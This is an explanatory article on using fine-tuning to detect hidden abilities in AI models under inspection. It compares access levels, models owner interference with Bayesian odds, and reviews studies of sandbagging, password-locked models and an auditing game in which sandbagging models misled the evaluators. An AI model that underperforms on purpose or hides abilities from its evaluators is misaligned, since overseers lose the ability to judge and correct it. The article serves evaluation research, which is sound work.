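# Fine-tuning a model under inspection: full weight access, LoRA-only access and the owner's API

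## Fine-tuning as an inspection tool and the three kinds of access

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a particular job. An outside inspector can use it to find out whether a model has an ability that ordinary testing did not show, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The inspector tests the model, trains it toward the suspected ability (the target ability), tests it again and compares the scores. The usefulness of this comparison depends on how freely the inspector can change the model and on whether the inspector or the model's owner carries out the training.

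The owner is the company or state that holds the model, and it may have reasons to hide or exaggerate what the model can do. The inspector is the outside party that tests the model without taking the owner's word, and it may work for a foreign government. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes related work that governments already do. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and since 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had a mandate that includes looking for vulnerabilities and backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Most published work on access considers a friendlier situation, in which a developer invites an evaluator in and the two agree on terms.

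### Why prompting can miss an ability

In an ordinary test, the inspector sends prompts to the model and grades the answers. Evaluators call this black-box access because the inspector sees only the inputs and outputs. A high score sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but a low score is much harder to read as an upper bound. The model may lack the ability, or its developer may have trained it to refuse such requests, a filter around the model may have blocked the answer, or the inspector may have asked in the wrong way. Inspectors can't try every possible prompt, so the result depends heavily on their technique.

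The model may also be sandbagging, or performing below its true ability on a test. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for AI developers, includes in its definition of deception a model noticing that it is being evaluated and underperforming. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the main limits of testing a model only just before release. An owner who wants a model to look weak could train it to sandbag.

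Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Methods include better prompts, software tools and more computing time per answer. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the inspector does not have to find the right wording. The argument that inspectors need this kind of access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites experiments in which harmful abilities that developers had tried to train away came back after further training on a small number of examples. It also warns that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

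Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box evidence. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit, though not always enough. Their main reason is that an answer to a query definitely comes from the system under audit, while evidence from other forms of access is less conclusive. This objection partly applies to fine-tuning, which changes the model being tested. A model that writes working exploits after a week of training on exploits may have learned to do so that week. But an inspector who distrusts the owner can't be sure where answers to plain queries come from either, since an owner who runs the model remotely could use a different model to answer them.

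### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a given text. Fine-tuning adjusts these numbers.

In supervised fine-tuning, the inspector collects prompts and writes or finds a good answer to each. The training program feeds a prompt *x* and its answer through the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on. From these it computes a loss, a single number that is large when the probabilities were small:

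L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), which gives for each parameter the effect that a slight change would have on the loss. Finally it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program repeats the cycle on successive batches of examples, often going through the whole set several times. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes are hyperparameters, the settings of a training run. By the end, the model is more likely to give answers like those in the examples, often to new prompts as well.

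Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a grader gives each one a reward. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that checks whether the code runs. The update then makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. This suits an inspector who can recognize success but cannot demonstrate it. It works poorly as a search tool when every attempt fails, because the rewards are then all equal and the update has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Training on supervised examples can help in that case, but it may teach the model what the inspector only meant to uncover.

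*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists fine-tuning with a custom loss function as a further option. The researcher supplies the loss formula and can add terms that penalize or encourage particular behavior. The paper also includes freezing parts of a model under this option, so that training doesn't change those parameters.

OpenAI combined several of these techniques on its own model gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reinforcement learning that rewarded only helpfulness removed the model's refusals without harming its abilities. To maximize its dangerous abilities, the researchers selected training data from the relevant fields and trained the model to use tools such as a web browser and a command line. The resulting models were still less capable overall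 than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

METR (2025), an outside evaluator, reviewed the method within narrow limits. OpenAI accepted recommendations on better elicitation or additional tests only if it could carry them out within 14 business days, and METR worked from information that OpenAI supplied. Such a review can catch poor technique, but it gives much less protection against an owner who misreports the results. In this case, publishing the weights provided a remedy because anyone with enough computing power could then attempt the training independently.

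### Three kinds of access

Full weight access lets the inspector read and change every parameter and run the training. For some models, the inspector can simply download the weights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), as of November 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for their less advanced models.

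With LoRA-only (low-rank adaptation) access, the original weights stay fixed, and the inspector may train only small low-rank matrices, called adapters, that are added to them. In hosted fine-tuning, the inspector sends data and settings to the owner's application programming interface (API), and the owner runs the training and serves the result. The inspector never holds the trained model and can only query whatever the owner puts behind the API.

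These three names mix two separate distinctions, which changes to the model are allowed and who runs the training. "LoRA-only" restricts the changes, whoever runs the training. With "hosted" access, the owner's service runs the training, but it might train adapters or every parameter. The table shows how the two can vary independently. It also lists whose computers are used, because an inspector who runs the training on the owner's machines still has to trust those machines.

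| Arrangement | Changes allowed | Who runs the training | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download of open weights | Any parameter, any loss function | Inspector | Inspector's |
| Full weights in a secure room at the owner's site | Any parameter, any loss function | Inspector | Owner's |
| LoRA adapters on a fixed copy of the model | Added matrices only | Inspector | Either party's |
| Flexible research API | Potentially any parameter and any loss function | Owner | Owner's |
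| Commercial fine-tuning service | Whatever the service offers | Owner | Owner's |

The secure room and the flexible API both come from proposals that Casper and colleagues discuss. They call the API arrangement "de facto white-box" access. They say it lets the auditor indirectly use every technique that full access to the weights allows, including fine-tuning, except copying the parameters. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model with complete access to it, then submits them for the owner to run on the real model. The API is equivalent to full access in this way if the owner runs what the auditor submitted. An inspector who does not take the owner's word cannot assume that. For that inspector, the research API is closer to the commercial service than to the secure room, however many kinds of training it permits.

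Working in the owner's building does not bring permission to train the model either. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a program in which four outside organizations work in a secure environment on the company's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay in which a team of six, with limited access, studies whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Neither organization describes its task as fine-tuning a model to search for hidden abilities. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's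 chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

### Why owners withhold the weights

Owners mainly fear theft and the loss of trade secrets. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for its development, remove its safeguards and study how its maker built it. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list model theft among seven categories of risk from outside evaluation and single out state-sponsored actors as a possible source. For an owner, a foreign government's inspector is therefore close to the worst case, since the inspector may work for the same state that the owner's security staff are guarding against.

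More limited access carries risks too. An evaluator who sees the probabilities of output tokens may be able to work out details of a model's architecture, and leaked fine-tuning data could show others how to get past the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues answer that other fields have managed comparable risks, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They admit that, without outside legal backing, companies may find it harder to enforce protective rules on auditors than on employees.

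### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to classify these arrangements. It grades access to the model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Grey-box access includes "unfiltered fine-tuning", which means training the model on the evaluator's own data, and a partial view of the model's internal numbers. White-box access adds fine-tuning with a custom loss function and full access to gradients and activations (the intermediate values inside the model). On a plain reading of "unfiltered", a hosted service that rejects dangerous training data does not meet the grey-box standard.

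Casper and colleagues had earlier placed fine-tuning at a different level. Their ordinary grey-box access excludes it, and de facto white-box access is the first level that allows it. A report that an inspector had "grey-box access" therefore does not show whether any training was possible. Both schemes mainly grade what an evaluator can do to the model. Charnock and colleagues treat APIs and on-site work as ways to make deep access safer for the owner, and do not define a separate level based on who runs the training.

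One paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining the grades of model access with the information and time that evaluators receive. It matches these levels to the EU code, under which "appropriate" measures may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods.

| Level | Model access | Reading of "appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training | Best practice |
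| AL2 | Grey-box, including unfiltered fine-tuning | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box, including custom loss functions | More innovative methods |

Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as state of the art because companies had already offered it to some outsiders. They placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because, in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. They judged that companies were clearly able to provide AL2.

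On their reading, AL1 is the minimum under the code, and an evaluator could do without fine-tuning. The code's wording gives some support to a stricter view. Under its appendix on model evaluations, evaluators are to get "adequate access", with activations and gradients "as appropriate". Developers also commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and keeps the risk of sandbagging low, with fine-tuning listed as one example of how to achieve this. Independent evaluators are to follow the same appendix. Since fine-tuning is only an example, a developer could argue that other methods suffice, but this would be hard to argue for a model suspected of hiding an ability.

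The appendix also bars developers from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluator's permission. This matters for hosted fine-tuning, where the inspector's material passes through the owner's servers. These commitments bind only the developers who sign and concern evaluators independent of the developer. They give foreign governments no right of access. The European Commission has separate powers under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to the models.

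## What success and failure in fine-tuning each show

When fine-tuning brings a model up to the target ability, this is usually direct evidence that the model can reach it. A failed run supports the opposite conclusion only if several assumptions hold, some of them about the owner's honesty.

### Lower and upper bounds

A model's ability on a set of tasks is the highest score it can reach under stated conditions, such as a given amount of further training and a given set of tools. One good result establishes a lower bound on that ability. If a model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises, its ability on such exercises is at least about 60%, give or take 10 points for chance, and it is higher if the inspector missed a better method. An upper bound must hold for every method that the stated conditions allow, including those that nobody has tried.

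A score after fine-tuning establishes a bound only for the training conditions used. If a model scores 5 before training and 60 afterward, the inspector has shown that it can reach 60 with that training, but not that it could have reached 60 without it.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning generally recovered more suppressed knowledge than the best of five prompt-based attacks. A fine-tuned score can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what better prompts might achieve, though the pattern is not guaranteed to hold. A better-funded fine-tuning run could also score higher.

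*When does capability elicitation bound risk* uses "elicitation" more strictly, to mean a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in a particular deployment. By that standard, an evaluator who gets the model to do something also needs an argument that it could not do much more.

### From a failed run to a missing ability

Suppose that an inspector trains a model to exploit software flaws and it still can't do it. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the inspector needs four premises:

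1. The model that went through the training was the model under inspection.
2. Whoever ran the training did so as the inspector asked, and the answers came from the resulting model.
3. This training would have brought the ability out if it had been there.
4. The owner could not do much better with more effort.

An inspector who trains the full weights on their own machines knows how the training was done, but still has to ask whether the owner handed over the right model. With hosted fine-tuning, the inspector has to rely on the owner both to run the training properly and to use the right model.

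Whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability depends partly on the training examples. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes a hypothetical developer who collects ten dangerous tasks and splits them at random, five for training and five for testing. If collusion is among the test tasks and the model is hiding only that ability, fine-tuning on the five training tasks may not bring it out.

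Training can also fail without any deception by the model. Human demonstrations may be worse than what the model can do with its own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants, so training such an agent to copy people could make it worse. In reinforcement learning, though, a model could hide an ability by never trying the strategies that would earn a reward, which researchers call exploration hacking.

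Researchers disagree about how often a model could keep an ability hidden during fine-tuning. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought this would be quite tricky when the model is fine-tuned directly on the task, since it would probably have to manipulate its own training. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that this would be hard for current models. Experiments on password-locked models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless a set trigger appears in the prompt, support the view that hiding is hard. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to unlock these models, but warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable where nobody can supply such demonstrations. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic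 Underperformance*, however, argues that training should easily stop sandbagging in some fields but that there is little hope of preventing it in others.

The premise about effort compares the inspector with the owner, because the inspector wants to know what the owner could achieve. The owner is hard to match, since it has the engineers who built the model, the training data and usually far more computing power. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes an easier comparison, in which a test team stands in for outside attackers and only has to be more capable than they are. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors can plausibly outdo a lone terrorist.

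OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss show what a serious fine-tuning attempt involves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and used the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods. The trained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in biological protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues regard poor scores as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own. OpenAI could reasonably infer this because it knew which model it had trained and how, which an outside inspector may not know.

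### How strongly a failure counts

An ability counts as present if the owner could bring it out with its own best effort. Let d be the chance that an honest run reveals an ability that is present. Let s be the chance that the owner spoils the run when the ability is present, whether by substituting another model or by interfering with the training. The value of d depends on the quality of the inspector's training and on any gap between the inspector's resources and the owner's. We assume for now that a model without the ability always fails.

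If the ability is present, the run can fail because the owner spoils it, which has probability s. It can also fail because the owner leaves it alone and the training misses the ability, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d). Together these give:

P(failure | present) = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

Since P(failure | absent) is 1, a failure favors absence by a likelihood ratio of:

LR = 1 / [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

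By Bayes' theorem, the inspector multiplies the earlier odds of absence by this ratio to get the new odds. The values of d and s in the table are illustrative, not estimates for any real model or owner.

| d | s | Likelihood ratio for absence | Chance of absence after a failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 71% |

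With d = 0.95 and s = 0.1, for example, the chance of failure with the ability present is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so failure is about 6.9 times (1/0.145) as likely without the ability as with it. An inspector who was 80% sure the ability was present before the failure would still give it a 37% chance afterward.

The ratio can never exceed 1/s, because the term (1 − s)(1 − d) cannot be negative and the denominator is therefore at least s. Perfect training, with d = 1, reaches this limit. If s is 0.1, a failure can favor absence by at most 10 to 1, and if s is 0.3, by at most 3.3 to 1. If absence and presence were equally likely beforehand, the chance of absence can then rise to at most 91% or 77%, respectively. DNA evidence has a similar limit. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every thousand comparisons of different people's samples, a reported match favors the samples coming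 from the same person by at most about 1,000 to 1, even if only one person in a billion shares the profile.

When d = 0.95 and s = 0.1, the ratio is 6.9, and an inspector may gain more from better safeguards than from better training. Safeguards that cut s to 0.01 raise the ratio to 16.8, while training that raises d to 0.99 raises it to 9.2.

A second failed run adds much less evidence than the first if the owner decides once whether to spoil every run. With d = 0.95 and s = 0.1, and with honest runs failing independently of one another, the chance of two failures with the ability present is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 0.102. The ratio therefore rises only from 6.9 to 9.8. Squaring 6.9 would give about 48, but that would be right only if the owner made a separate decision for each run. Honest runs may not be independent either, since a flaw in the training data would affect all of them.

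The evidence for a high d comes mostly from models that researchers altered on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. They caution that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons, and that ten models are too few for statistical guarantees.

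### Why the owner's motive matters

The probability s applies only to an owner whose model has the ability, since that owner has the most to hide. An owner whose model lacks the ability gains nothing by spoiling the run, because it would fail anyway. Spoiling it would therefore leave the likelihood ratio unchanged.

An owner's good overall record can therefore mislead an inspector. Suppose an owner has 100 models, ten of which have the ability, and spoils the runs on five of those ten. Its overall rate of interference is 5%, but s is 50%. With d = 0.95, an inspector who used the overall rate would calculate a ratio of about 10 instead of the correct 1.9.

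Trial runs have the same weakness. An inspector might first use the owner's service to train the model on a harmless skill. Success would show that the service works and that the inspector's methods suit that skill. It would be weak evidence about a later run on cyberattacks, because the owner can tell the two runs apart and interfere only with the cyberattack run.

The threat of discovery can lower s. An owner has reason to cheat when the benefit of keeping an ability secret exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught. That benefit is probably greatest for the most dangerous abilities, so s may be highest where a wrong conclusion would do the most damage. An owner that has not discovered an ability has no specific reason to hide it, although it might spoil every run in a sensitive field as a precaution.

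### Revealing an ability or teaching it

An owner who wants its model to look weak has no reason to fake a success. But a success doesn't prove that the ability was present, because a model without it can sometimes succeed too. If such a model always failed, a single success would be proof even when s is high. Let f be the chance that a run succeeds when the ability was absent. A success is then (1 − s)d/f times as likely if the ability was present as if it was absent. With d = 0.95 and s = 0.1, this ratio is about 17 if f is 0.05, but only 4.3 if f is 0.2. The ratio for a failure also shrinks, because it is multiplied by 1 − f.

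One source of false successes is training that teaches the model an ability it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes accessible behavior more likely from training that expands the set of behaviors the model can reach. Both training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can do either. Good demonstrations can teach behavior the model would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original state may only amplify existing behavior.

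Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often reveals abilities a model already has. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied artificial tasks on which they could examine a model's inner workings. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" over them. Further training on a relevant task revived a covered ability within a few steps. A single fine-tuning run can also both reveal existing abilities and add new ones. On one set of free-response biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute its improvement in biology after fine-tuning partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability.

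The amount that a model has to learn is a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training. They measure learning in bits. For each training example, they record the model's loss just before it learns from that example. They add up these losses over the first pass through the data and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

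EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i, θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. The result, called excess description length (EDL), estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed. Training on random labels gives an EDL of about zero, because memorizing them does not help with new examples.

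Suppose a model's loss starts at 2 bits per answer and ends at 0.2. If the loss stays at 2 for five examples and then drops, each of the five adds 1.8 bits above the final loss, for a total excess of 9 bits. If it drops after 5,000 examples, the total is 9,000 bits. The scores before and after training could be the same in both cases.

Revealing an ability can take very little training because the examples only have to show which existing skill the model should use. "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which one is wanted. Teaching a skill with many parts takes longer because the model has to see the parts before it can generalize. Donoway and colleagues expect the information absorbed per example to fall steadily when training reveals an ability, and to rise for a time when training teaches one. In one experiment, first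 teaching a model multiplication in a different notation cut the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and finds that revealing a capability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level of performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one.

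EDL has drawbacks as an inspection tool. It depends on the training settings, and its current form covers only supervised fine-tuning. A model that is only learning the expected answer format also improves quickly at first, which can look like fine-tuning revealing an ability the model already had. Calculating EDL also requires accurate loss figures, which the owner supplies in hosted fine-tuning.

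Fast improvement does not prove that anyone hid the ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, which made it less useful for detecting those that were. An inspector with the weights can also try resetting a few of the model's internal values, which is how Le, Tan and Williams-King unlocked password-locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). This edit supplies no information about individual questions, so it can teach the model little.

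How much the distinction matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. If the owner has declared that a model lacks an ability, a run that taught the ability does not show that the declaration was false. If the inspector wants to know what the owner could soon do with the model, a taught ability counts too, because the owner could repeat the training. The amount of training still matters, since almost any ability might count as present with enough of it. An inspector can set a limit beforehand, such as 1,000 examples, and treat the ability as present only if training within that limit brings it out.

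### An owner who exaggerates

Some owners want a model to look stronger than it is. A company may want to impress investors, and a state may want to deter a rival or win concessions for limiting a system that does not work. With hosted fine-tuning, such an owner can accept the inspector's data, then answer queries with a larger model or a version it has already trained on the target task. The inspector sees the score rise after training but has no direct way to tell what caused it.

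The result is then a lower bound on the ability of whatever produced the answers. If another of the owner's AI systems produced them, the inspector has learned that the owner has a system with that ability, which may be what a foreign government most wants to know, but has learned nothing about the model it named. If human experts wrote the answers, or the owner had seen the test questions, the inspector has not even learned that such a system exists.

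Full weight access discourages this bluff because the owner would have to hand over the stronger model. The inspector would then hold a model that really has the ability, and would only be unsure whether the owner uses that model under the stated name.

Selective reporting is an easier way to exaggerate. If each run has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, an owner that makes 20 independent runs has a 64% chance of at least one success to report. Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting outside access to the same model prevents developers from disclosing only their best runs. They also expect more time and resources to reduce false positives, or overestimates of dangerous abilities. More time helps with honest mistakes, but it would expose a substituted model only if the inspector used it to check the model's identity.

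If the owner exaggerates the model's abilities, failure is more convincing than success because it goes against the owner's interest. Suppose s is 0, d is 0.95 and f is 0.3. A failure then favors absence of the ability by 0.7/0.05, or 14 to 1, while a success favors presence by only 0.95/0.3, or about 3 to 1. An inspector who does not know the owner's motive has to allow for both s and f. The motive may also vary between abilities. For example, a company might play down its model's skill at cyberattacks and overstate its value for scientific research.

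## Full access to the weights

With full access to the weights, the inspector runs the training, so the owner can't interfere with it or answer with a different model. In the formula for a failed run, s is then only the chance that the owner handed over the wrong weights. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about d, the chance that an honest run reveals an ability the model has. Results on models that researchers trained to hide an ability range from full recovery after one example to very little recovery.

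### What the inspector can do with the weights

One use of a custom loss function is to add a penalty for changing the model more than necessary:

L(θ) = L_target(θ) + β · D(θ, θ₀)

Here L_target is the usual loss on the target examples, θ₀ is the original model, and D measures how far the trained model's answers to unrelated prompts have moved from the original's. A larger β protects the model's other behavior more strongly. This matters because training can damage a model, and a damaged model's low score is weak evidence of what it could do before. When Taylor and colleagues trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, scores on most other tests fell. A simpler safeguard, mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, made no noticeable difference.

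The inspector can also train every parameter, which removes any doubt about whether small adapters have enough capacity. The inspector can continue the model's pretraining too, the initial phase in which it learned from large amounts of plain text. Continued pretraining on virology papers, for example, would give the model background knowledge before it sees any demonstrations. Such training is more likely to teach an ability than to reveal one, so it mainly helps an inspector who wants to know what the owner could soon build.

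An inspector who holds the weights can also repeat the fine-tuning as many times as needed, which matters because results can vary widely between runs. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, instructed the open model Qwen3-32B to underperform and then trained all its weights on correct demonstrations. Over five runs, its accuracy on a grade-school science test averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Four runs at 91% and one at 19% would produce those figures, and an inspector limited to one run might then have seen only the 19%.

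Suppose a fine-tuning run carried out honestly has a 60% chance of revealing an ability, and runs fail independently. Five runs would then all miss the ability only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the inspector has the right weights and a model without the ability always fails, five failures favor absence by about 98 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 for a single failure. Varying the data and the method makes the runs more nearly independent. The best run also needs retesting on fresh questions, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

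The owner sees none of this work, so it doesn't learn which ability the inspector suspects or which questions the tests contain, and it can't prepare answers to them. The inspector also controls all the text that reaches the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question). If the owner ran the model, it could add an instruction there telling the model to underperform.

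### Password-locked models

Password-locked models let researchers test a method for recovering hidden abilities on an ability they know the model has. Greenblatt and Roger unlocked theirs with a few demonstrations, which often worked even when they came from a restricted domain. When nobody could write demonstrations but someone could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often recovered the ability too, though somewhat less reliably.

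*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values as it runs. It covers both password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, whose extra training changes the internal values as well as the answers when the password is missing. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked for code generation.

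Niyigaba and colleagues got much weaker results from fine-tuning on two of the benchmark's password-locked models. They tested a base model and an instruction-tuned model from Mistral, along with circuit-broken versions of both. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the three training results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
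|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning LoRA adapters only | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training small changes to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Fine-tuning every weight did far worse on the password-locked models than putting five worked examples in the prompt, but on the circuit-broken base model it did about twice as well as the examples. An inspector who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated at least one model, even with complete access.

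The choice of training examples may explain part of the failure. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Le and colleagues, who worked with password-locked models from the same benchmark, used WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If the models mainly hide hazardous knowledge, general-knowledge demonstrations may have been too different from it.

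### The auditing game

The most realistic test so far is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran with members from the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. A blue team of similar size received the weights and had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence. It had 160 person-hours to work without training the models, then 80 more in which it could train them.

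The red team made the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless a password was present. The three benign models came from other sources, and two of them had odd habits that the red team had added to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was the small Llama model with 300 extra layers that did nothing, which raised its size from 8 billion to 73 billion parameters.

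| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion without training | With training | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd writing habits | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% | Right |
| Yew | Benign small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

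Without training, the blue team was right only about Oak. It was confident that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts had misled it, as the prompts sometimes raised the benign models' scores more than Cedar's. Simple detectors that read the model's internal values flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The detectors also gave false alarms on some of the odd habits.

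Yew's case is relevant to owners who exaggerate a model's size. Yew was an 8-billion-parameter model padded to a larger size. The blue team expected more from a model that large and took its weak scores as a sign of sandbagging. The team never discovered the padding, even though it had the weights and the original small model for comparison.

Once training was allowed, the blue team used a single demonstration for each test. It looked for a question that the model kept getting wrong and that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, kept getting right. It then trained the model on Claude's answer for up to 64 passes and kept the version that scored highest on the whole test. Taylor and colleagues give the learning rates and hardware but do not specify whether the training changed all the weights or only adapters. The red team had used LoRA adapters to train Oak to sandbag.

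The table compares scores, in percent, before and after this training. It includes runs from the game and later runs by the researchers.

| Model and test | Before | After one demonstration | With the password, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning problems | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar, expert science questions | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28 | 64 | 41 |
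| Baobab (benign), expert science questions | 55 | 65 | n/a |
| Maple (benign), tic-tac-toe | 5 | 59 | n/a |
| Small Llama reference (benign), reasoning problems | 61 | 71 | n/a |

Training on one demonstration brought both sandbaggers at least up to the level that the password unlocked. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking exercises, compared with 13 from the password. The original Llama model, which hid nothing, scored 56 on these exercises and 63 after the same kind of training, so Oak ended about where an honest version of the model would have. The red team's training had probably damaged Oak in ways that the password didn't reverse, and the demonstration probably also improved Oak beyond its original level.

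Some benign models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points in science, which kept the blue team wrongly suspicious of it. The tic-tac-toe gains were larger but easier to explain, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

The blue team's final score of two out of five understates what the method could do. The team ran out of time before it trained any model on the hacking exercises, and Oak's big gain on them only appeared in the researchers' later analysis. The researchers think this gain would have exposed Oak, and that training Yew would probably have cleared it. They also note that success in hindsight is weak evidence that a team under time pressure would have succeeded.

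### Training on the wrong task

The blue team did train Oak, but on other tasks. It used one demonstration from a reasoning test and one from a programming test, and Oak's hacking score didn't change. The team took this as a sign of honesty and lowered its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%, which changed its verdict from correct to wrong.

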